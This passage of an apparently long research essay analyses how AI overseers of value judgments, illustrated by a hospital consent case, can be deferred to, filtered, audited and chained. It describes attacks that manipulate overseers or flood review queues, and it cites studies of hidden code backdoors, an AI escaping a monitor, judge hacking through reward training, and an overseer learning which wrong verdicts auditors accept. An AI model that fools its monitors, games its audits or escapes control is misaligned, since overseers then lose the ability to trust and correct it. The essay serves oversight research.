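This formula assumes that whoever receives the case is never wrong. If the high-bandwidth overseer gets only 95% of such cases right, a handover has an expected loss of 1.5 (0.5 for the review and 1 for that overseer's mistakes), and the threshold falls to 92.5%. The overseer who was 95% sure should then refuse without asking anyone.

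"Learning to defer" methods train the rule for handing over a case on the performance of whoever takes it. An older approach, Chow's rule, has a model decline a case whenever its own uncertainty is too high. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), which reviews this work, explains that the best rule sends up the cases that the expert is expected to handle better, which are not always the most uncertain ones. If a patient's wishes are evenly balanced, the high-bandwidth overseer may be just as unsure after reading the other 39 records. The expert's advantage is greatest where the low-bandwidth overseer is confident and wrong, and Chow's rule would not send those cases up.

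A learned rule therefore needs examples of confident mistakes, and deferral tends to hide them. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies systems that learn while they work, from human feedback that arrives late and covers only some cases. If the hospital gets feedback from the high-bandwidth overseer only on deferred files, it never finds out which other files should have been deferred. Sending the overseer a random sample of those other files helps more with this problem than with accuracy. In the example above, 20 of the 875 requests that were not deferred needed a full view, so a random sample of 100 from the 875 should include two or three of them. This is a slow way to collect examples, but the low-bandwidth overseer's blind spots don't affect which ones are found.

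Some systems look for signs of trouble other than a stated score. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* stresses that a warning must come while recovery is still possible, which for a letter means before anyone posts it. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a model estimates its chance of success as it writes, so that it can stop partway and call a stronger model. The gains depend on how well calibrated that estimate is, and the work the paper cites found that models' judgments of their own correctness are informative but imperfect. Other systems call for help when several cheap models disagree. Models often choose the same wrong answer, so agreement among them would be weak evidence that a case doesn't need to be escalated.

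Existing models differ a lot in how readily they hand over a decision. *Act or Escalate?* tested eight models on tasks such as approving loans and moderating comments. It gave them the past accuracy of predictions like theirs and measured the accuracy at which each was as likely to act as to hand over. That accuracy was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family. When the models had to rely on their own sense of their accuracy, they overestimated it in 66% of the combinations of model and condition.

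After training on worked calculations that weighed mistakes against handovers, Qwen3.5-9B made nearly every decision correctly, even on a task it hadn't trained on. But the prompt still told the model how accurate it was. Without that figure, the model made one up, typically 75% to 85%, and only 48% to 68% of its decisions were right when a mistake counted four times as much as a handover. The prompt couldn't supply the figure for a new kind of value judgment, because nobody would know it.

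The evidence is mixed on whether models defer in moral cases. In *Act or Escalate?*, models readily handed over the moral dilemmas. But *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared how people and models choose between patients who need a transplant, and the models expressed indecision far less often. Claude 3.5 did so more than the other models, but still much less than people.

The wording may explain some of the difference, since it is easier to say yes when asked whether to hand over a decision than to volunteer that you can't choose. Neither pattern is good for deferral. A model that hands over almost every case has a high s but leaves the high-bandwidth overseer to decide most cases, while a model that hardly ever hesitates has an s close to zero. Neither study tested whether the models handed over the cases where reading more would have changed the answer. The 0.6 in the calculation is invented,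 and these studies provide no measured figure to replace it for value judgments.

### Writing to the high-bandwidth overseer

An attacker who can trigger a flag can get a person to read an entire file. The limits on what passes between copies don't prevent this, because the flag is only a yes-or-no answer. Once it is raised, the attacker can use anything in the file to influence the reader.

If withdrawals of consent aren't passed up to the high-bandwidth overseer, the partner in the hospital case can stay quiet, because the low-bandwidth group refuses the sister anyway. If they are passed up, the partner can add a page about how frightened the patient is of the sister and how badly the hospital's last phone call upset the patient. A group of copies would have reduced that page to a few short answers, but the high-bandwidth overseer reads it as a story, and a decent person may well be moved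 by it.

An attacker who knows how the flags work can choose which overseer to face. Even with a better-informed overseer added, the system is only as secure against this attacker as whichever overseer is easier to fool in the case at hand.

An attacker can also use flags to waste staff time. At five minutes a file, 125 files take more than ten hours a day. If the attacker raises the rate of false flags from 10% to 20%, the number of files rises to 220, and the same staff have less than three minutes for each. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* covers the ordinary form of this problem, in which cases queue up for experts and the system has to take the queue into account. An attacker would create the queue on purpose, and a hurried reader is more likely to miss record 31.

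Random draws are harder to exploit, since the partner can neither cause nor prevent one. This protects the hospital against someone with a single file, but someone who can plant the same text in 20 files has a 93% chance that at least one will be drawn when 12.5% of files are drawn at random.

Limiting the high-bandwidth overseer to "send", "refuse" or "ask" keeps a corrupted overseer from passing the attack back to the copies, but its verdict can still be wrong. If distillation uses these verdicts as examples, a model learns to repeat the mistake in files that the partner never touched. Checking the high-bandwidth overseer is a task for an audit.

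Deferral does reduce accidental exposure. Saunders pointed out that the more high-bandwidth copies a system uses, the more likely one of them is to come across something that corrupts it. If one file in 10,000 contains such a text, a hospital that reads all 1,000 files a day in full will encounter one about every ten days. With deferral, it will encounter one about every 80 days, unless such texts tend to raise flags.

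### Experts outside the group

Christiano proposed addressing lost competence by letting the group learn from outside sources, including human experts. The group needs a good policy for using these sources, and it can store what it learns in a form as rich as anything a model might have learned directly. It must still weigh the benefits of using the sources against the risks. He thought this approach might at least separate the problem from that of training the AI.

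Consulting an outside expert differs from deferral because the group treats the expert's answer as evidence, which it can compare with other evidence or ignore. A high-bandwidth overseer's answer is the verdict, and training may copy it. If somebody fools the expert, the group gets bad advice, but nobody has trained the overseer to think like someone who has been fooled. This helps only if the group can tell good advice from bad, which may be hard because it is asking the expert where its own judgment falls short.

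Wei Dai had two objections. If the low-level copies can do little more than carry out literal instructions, it is unclear why one should learn about people's needs through them, when ordinary machine learning could study the same texts, recordings and human answers directly. The other objection is a dilemma about the expert:

1. If the group gives the expert large pieces of the case, an attack in them may corrupt the expert, and the group then learns from corrupted answers.
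2. If the group gives the expert only small pieces, the expert can't use the tacit knowledge that made them worth asking.

Moving the person outside the group changes neither of these. An input size large enough for good judgment but too small for an attack would resolve the dilemma. Christiano's guesses leave little room for one, since records 12 and 31 together are already well past the size he thought unsafe. Current models may withstand more than he assumed, but the tests that suggest this did not involve moral persuasion.

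Another option is to change which cases the expert reads. Saunders noted that the limit on inputs applies while overseers are working, not while people prepare them. Experts could spend as long as they liked writing a manual of ways small questions go wrong, and others could attack the overseers in practice runs before anyone relied on them. He thought this would be safe because people would be doing it under normal circumstances. A hospital could show experienced nurses hundreds of complete files that were closed before the partner met the patient, so the partner can't have influenced them. It could then turn what the nurses notice into questions such as "who signed the form?"

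That avoids the dilemma for knowledge that carries over from one case to the next, but the nurses still can't say what is odd about this patient's file without reading it.

### Filtering what the overseer reads

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who has written about amplification, wanted high-bandwidth overseers. He thought a low-bandwidth overseer was unlikely to be competitive, that is, to perform well enough for people to choose it over AI systems built without such precautions. He expected to deal with strange or manipulative inputs through "something like filtered-HCH", a tree of people who read freely once a filter has removed dangerous material. He also expected the human to leave the process fairly early, once the model had learned how to divide up questions.

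One suggested filter would have some copies read the records of other copies' work and stop any copy that seems to have gone wrong, which would take roughly twice the resources. Saunders suggested having two AI debaters argue over whether a question was too manipulative for an overseer to look at. He also imagined a skeptical judge who throws out whatever they don't understand, backed by a model that throws out anything unlike its training examples, though he admitted that this might fail in some obvious way.

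Wei Dai's dilemma also applies to every filter. A filter that reads small pieces will miss an argument that works only as a whole, and one that reads the whole text is open to attack. But a filter has an advantage over an overseer because it only has to output "pass" or "block". To do harm, a text must get past the filter and also mislead the reader, and the two may have different weaknesses.

But a determined attacker may find a text that does both. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that safety schemes which rely on helper models will fail if the main system exploits the helpers, and that we should expect helpers to be exploitable. It subjectively rates the risk as medium for amplification that imitates people and high for debate and similar methods. The risk is lower for amplification because a system trained to imitate has little incentive to fool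 its helper, but the partner, who writes the input, has every incentive to do so.

Filters can also block the information that matters most to a moral judgment. A note in which the patient says "my partner will tell you not to listen to me" might resemble an attack, because it is alarming and urges the reader to distrust somebody. In an exchange with Christiano about AI filters that guard people against persuasion, one critic imagined changing their mind in a direction their own AI hadn't predicted. The AI would warn them that other people's filters might flag them for saying so. Moral progress would then depend more on what filters predict and let through than on what people think.

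Hubinger's objection to low-bandwidth overseers is still worth taking seriously. Wei Dai, who disagreed with him about much else, observed that anyone can make a tree of people safe by telling them to answer only simple arithmetic questions. Calling a system safe means little without specifying how capable it is, and Hubinger called this a good point. Wei Dai recalled that Christiano was about evenly split between the two kinds of overseer.

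For value judgments, the choice between deferring and filtering depends on which mistakes are easier to catch. Deferral fails when the low-bandwidth overseer doesn't realize it needs help. With filtering, every case reaches a reader who could fall for an attack, so this approach fails when the filter misses one. In the hospital, most of the files that matter contain a fact nobody thought to ask about and no attack, which favors letting someone read them. The partner's file, however, contains both an attack and a fact of this kind.

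## What an audit of the higher tier can show

A case that reaches the high-bandwidth overseer goes no further. If the partner's page persuades that overseer, the hospital refuses the sister, and unless she complains, only an audit would catch the mistake.

An "audit" can mean checking a sample of past verdicts, searching for inputs that make the overseer fail, or inspecting the record of what the overseer read and why it decided as it did. In the hospital, an auditor would reread closed files, write hostile notes to see whether any make the overseer fail, or check whether the overseer opened record 31 before it refused.

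### Checking a sample of past verdicts

Suppose an auditor rereads 3,000 files picked at random and finds no wrong verdict. If the overseer's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean sample of *n* files is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that makes this chance 5%:

1. (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05
2. Taking logarithms, *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
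3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 clean checks, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%, which still allows about 1,000 failures in a million cases. In the earlier example, the high-bandwidth overseer received 125 files a day, so 3,000 files are 24 days of its work. Rereading them at five minutes each takes 250 hours.

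The rule assumes that the auditor recognizes every failure. If the auditor catches only a share *d* of them, the bound becomes 3/(*n* × *d*). For an auditor who notices half of the wrong verdicts, the bound doubles to 0.2%. An auditor who would have made the same mistakes as the overseer has a *d* close to zero, so a clean sample is almost no evidence of a low failure rate.

Even with a perfect auditor, the bound applies to the average failure rate over the files that happened to come in. Suppose the overseer fails whenever a file contains a certain kind of frightening story, and one file in 10,000 contains one. A sample of 3,000 files then has a 74% chance of including none. If the partner writes such a story the following week, the overseer will fail on that file, whatever the average was. If the trick spreads, the average changes too.

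*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that could help auditors learn more from a small sample. The researchers estimate the probability that a model will misbehave on each question, instead of recording whether it did. They turn these probabilities into scores, fit a line to the ten highest, and extend the line to predict how likely misbehavior is on the worst question in a much larger set. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk of misuse among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time.

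A hospital could apply this to a model overseer by running each file many times. But the method assumes that the test questions and later questions come from the same source. The misuse tests also simulated attackers who did not adapt to the model's answers, and the partner might adapt.

### Searching for inputs that cause failure

At the pace Christiano assumed, ten people write 2 million questions a year, so they need 50 years to get through 10<sup>8</sup>. His guess that a guided search, by people trying to write attacks, does 10 to 1,000 times better than random questions shortens this considerably:

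| Advantage over random questions | Time for ten people to do the equivalent of 10<sup>8</sup> |
|---|---|
| None | 50 years |
| 10 times | 5 years |
| 1,000 times | About two and a half weeks |

If 10<sup>8</sup> questions turn up no attacks, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of three attacks per 10<sup>8</sup> questions. To lower that bound to one, the team needs three times as many questions without an attack, which takes between eight weeks and 15 years if the search is guided. An auditor could check the guess about guided search by training a weakness into a model and timing the team's search for it, although a planted weakness may be easier to find than a natural one.

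A program can search a model overseer for failures much faster. If the model answers 1,000 short questions a second, 10<sup>8</sup> questions take 28 hours. The slow part is then deciding which answers count as failures.

None of this applies to whole case files. The hospital's 40 records contain about 400 words. Even at Shannon's lowest rate for running text, that is about 1,300 bits, so there are nearly 10<sup>400</sup> plausible files of that length. A search 1,000 times better than random removes only about ten of the 1,300 bits.

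A search of files can therefore try only a tiny fraction of them. It is still worth doing, because one successful attack proves the overseer has a weakness. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, but it may be reassuring if real attackers will search the same places less thoroughly than the auditors did. The partner has one file and probably one attempt, but someone who can practice on a copy of the overseer could try as many notes as the auditors did.

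### Reliability amplification

If an audit turns up failures, adding copies of the overseer may or may not help. Christiano uses "reliability amplification" to mean combining mostly reliable copies into a more reliable group. Amplification needs something like this because splitting up the work compounds errors. If an answer depends on ten copies and each goes wrong 1% of the time, the answer is bad almost 10% of the time.

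He proposed that three copies discuss the case and each suggest an action. They then vote for every suggestion they find acceptable, and the group picks at random among those with the most votes. If copies fail independently with probability ε, at least two of the three fail with a probability of about 3ε<sup>2</sup>. Whether this makes up for the errors that splitting adds depends on how good the copies are to begin with:

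| One copy fails | A group of ten fails | Two of three such groups fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 2.6% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.03% |

In the top row, a round of splitting and voting makes the overseer worse. The break-even failure rate in this example is about one in 300.

The calculation also assumes that two sound copies can recognize each other's suggestions as sound. Christiano's counterexample has 99 good answers and one bad one. If copies that chose different good answers can't agree that both are fine, voting can never push the failure rate below 1%. Value judgments often have several acceptable answers. One copy might suggest phoning the patient and another might suggest sending a nurse, and both need to see that either is acceptable. The copies also need to be about equally capable, since a much cleverer corrupted copy could steer the other two. Arguing also leaves them less time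 to spend on the file.

Voting can slightly increase the error rate under an attack, because the attack affects every copy alike. If the partner's page misleads a copy nine times in ten, a majority of three gets that file wrong 97% of the time. An auditor can often tell an attack from bad luck by running the same file through several fresh copies. A failure that doesn't recur was probably bad luck, and one that recurs every time comes from an attack or a shared blind spot. The test is harder with a human overseer, because a human remembers the file.

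### How many opinions a panel contains

A panel of different models is an obvious substitute for a panel of copies. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges who would supply the same amount of information:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this to models that choose the better of two answers. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each. The average correlation was 0.21, which makes the ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right more than 90% of the time on a general test. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three are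 equivalent to 1.4 independent judges by the same formula.

On a set of safety comparisons, which are closer to value judgments, the same three models averaged only 71%, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. The majority vote of a mixed panel of six leading and five weaker models was right 71.3% of the time on this set, compared with 68.0% for the three. On the general test, the three leading models did better, 93.3% to 91.5%. More independent evidence therefore doesn't guarantee a better verdict, because it may come from worse judges.

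Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people. The nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. More sophisticated ways of counting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

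For a hospital that uses models as auditors, the main worry is mistakes that all the auditors make. If the overseer is a similar model, the cases that every auditor approves will include many where they all share the overseer's blind spot.

### Inspecting the record

A full record would list the pages the overseer opened, in order, with its notes and provisional verdict after each. Ought's Patchwork kept no recoverable log of what people unlocked, so nobody could have done this kind of audit with it.

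Suppose the record shows that the overseer planned to ask the patient, then opened the partner's page and decided to refuse. If the overseer is a model, the auditor can give a fresh copy the file without that page. If the verdict changes, the page was decisive. That doesn't prove the page was an attack, since removing record 31 would also change the verdict. The partner's page is suspicious because it decided the case and its author wanted that result. A program can search the log for that combination without anyone reading the page, as long as the hospital knows who wrote what.

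An auditor who opens the page to check whether it misled the overseer may be misled too. Wei Dai's dilemma about outside experts also applies to auditors.

A record of what each overseer read also helps after someone has recognized an attack. The hospital can find every overseer who read the text used in it, reopen their cases and remove those verdicts from the training data. A sample of past verdicts would reveal only the affected cases that happened to be in it.

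Stated reasons are less reliable than a list of opened pages, because an overseer may write down a reason that had little effect on its decision. But they can reveal differences that verdicts don't. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority human verdict on 88% to 89% of ethical judgments, about the rate at which people agreed with each other, but the models and the people chose different moral grounds. An overseer might say "ask the patient" because a complaint would embarrass the hospital. An auditor who checked only verdicts would pass that answer, and the difference would show up later, in a file where nobody is likely to complain.

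### Who can audit a value judgment

To check a verdict that depends on the whole file, the auditor has to read the whole file. An auditor who sees only the overseer's summary, "consent withdrawn in writing, sister refused", will approve for the same reason as the copy that collected 40 reports.

A hospital should also have its auditors reach their own verdict before they see the overseer's. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), people evaluating an AI system's answers became more confident in them after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Reaching a verdict first is slower, because auditors can't skim the file for whatever supports a conclusion they already have.

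Careful auditors may then disagree with each other. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people judged 100 everyday dilemmas with the consequences of each action written out. Kappa was only about 0.32 to 0.36 for which action was preferable, but 0.92 for what would benefit the person described. Specialists can disagree too. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional-support replies, and their kappa was 0.80 for how far a reply soothes but 0.40 for how far it endorses. The 0.40 figure is imprecise because they rated only 60 replies in common.

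Written rules help if they are specific. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked six people whether a response broke one particular rule. A model judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), about as well as they agreed with each other.

Broad principles leave more room for interpretation. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), three models checked answers against OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. The questions forced a choice between two legitimate values. Each pair of models agreed about 70% of the time (overall kappa 0.42), and much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same principles.

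The rule for combining such judges can change an audit's result severalfold. Zhang and colleagues looked at the questions on which five OpenAI models differed most from each other. All five failed the check on 9.7% of these questions if a majority of the judges had to object, and on 49.4% if one objection was enough.

Disagreement also makes attacks harder to detect by sampling. Suppose an auditor disagrees with a good overseer on 5% of files because careful people differ. A sample of 3,000 files then contains about 150 disputed verdicts, and the number varies by a dozen or so from one sample to the next. If attacks corrupted another 0.1% of verdicts, they would add three, which is too few to notice in the total.

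The hospital could count only verdicts that no careful reader would defend, which would lower the count but miss subtler failures. It could also ask auditors narrower questions, such as whether the overseer found out who signed the form. The gap between 0.32 and 0.92 suggests that people will agree much more about some questions of this sort, but somebody has to think of each question beforehand.

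### Chains of overseers

The high-bandwidth overseer may also be a model more capable than anyone available to audit it. One proposal is a chain in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which, if it passes, checks one that is stronger still. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call this nested scalable oversight and try to calculate how often it would work.

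They treat each check as a game between a Guard, who oversees, and a Houdini, who tries to defeat the oversight. Every model gets a rating for each role on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. With ratings *G* and *H*:

chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*H* − *G*)/400</sup>)

A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in 11. Engels and colleagues then relate these ratings to general ability, which they measure by each model's score on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. They describe skill at a game as flat until a player is able enough to play at all, then rising in a straight line, and levelling off when further ability no longer helps.

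They tested four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy. In Debate, a judge who can't see the source text chooses between two debaters. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides malicious behavior in a working program and the Guard inspects the code. In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates what happens.

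| Game | What greater general ability does | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Helps the judge, barely affects debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Helps both sides, Guards more | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Helps Houdinis more than Guards | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Helps Guards, barely affects Houdinis | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is close to chance, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. The other games have much lower scores, but random players almost never win them.

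These estimates already use the best number of checks for each game. More checks make every step smaller, but all of them have to succeed, so their chances multiply. The formulas show the trade-off for a 400-point gap in general ability, if a point of ability adds one point of skill in either role:

| Checks in the chain | Guard has a 400-point advantage at equal ability | Guard has no advantage at equal ability |
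|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 6% |
| 3 | 56% | 3% |
| 4 | 52% | 2% |

A chain helps only when the task favors the overseer, and nobody has measured whether auditing a value judgment does. Finding the one page in a long file that swayed a verdict seems similar to Backdoor Code, where stronger models gained more as attackers than as overseers. However, they gained mainly because more of their backdoors worked, and the backdoors they wrote were no subtler.

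The success rates are rough for three reasons. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so any rate for a 400-point gap is extrapolated. The researchers prompted the models to deceive instead of training them to. They also measured only single checks and multiplied the results as if the checks were independent. Three checks that each work 80% of the time all succeed 51% of the time if they are independent, but 80% of the time if one shared weakness decides all three. In that case, running the chain again would give the same result.

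Later experiments have also tested single checks. *FormalJudge* (2026) tested all 16 pairings of judge and agent from four sizes of one model family, with the judges asked to detect deception in the agents' work. Judges working without formal verification became less accurate as the agents grew stronger, and letting them reason at length didn't reliably help. When they used it, accuracy stayed above 90% for every size of agent, even with the smallest judge. A hospital could check part of its consent policy this way, such as whether the person who signed is the patient, but it would first have to put the policy into formal terms.

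Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, questions whether the gap in ability is the right thing to measure. Wang trained small models on school mathematics problems, with a judge's approval as their only reward. The judge saw each solution but not the correct answer, so training was in effect a search for wrong solutions that the judge would accept. With one judge, the approval rate for the smallest model's answers rose from 57% to 91%, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%. A stronger judge accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

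In the main comparison, the judge with the larger ability advantage over the model was fooled 3.5 times sooner, the opposite of what would be expected if the ability gap determined how long a judge held out. How thoroughly a judge was fooled depended more on how well it could tell right answers from wrong ones before training, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across 12 pairings. That is too few pairings to rule out an effect of the ability gap. Nearly all the judges were also at least as large as the models they judged, so the study provides little evidence about auditors weaker than the overseer.

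Still, the judges that made fewer honest mistakes were also harder to exploit, so ordinary sampling has some value against attackers. That value lasts only while the auditor isn't used to train the overseer. If the hospital rewards its overseer for passing audits, the overseer can learn which wrong verdicts the auditor accepts, and a clean sample may then show only that it has learned them.
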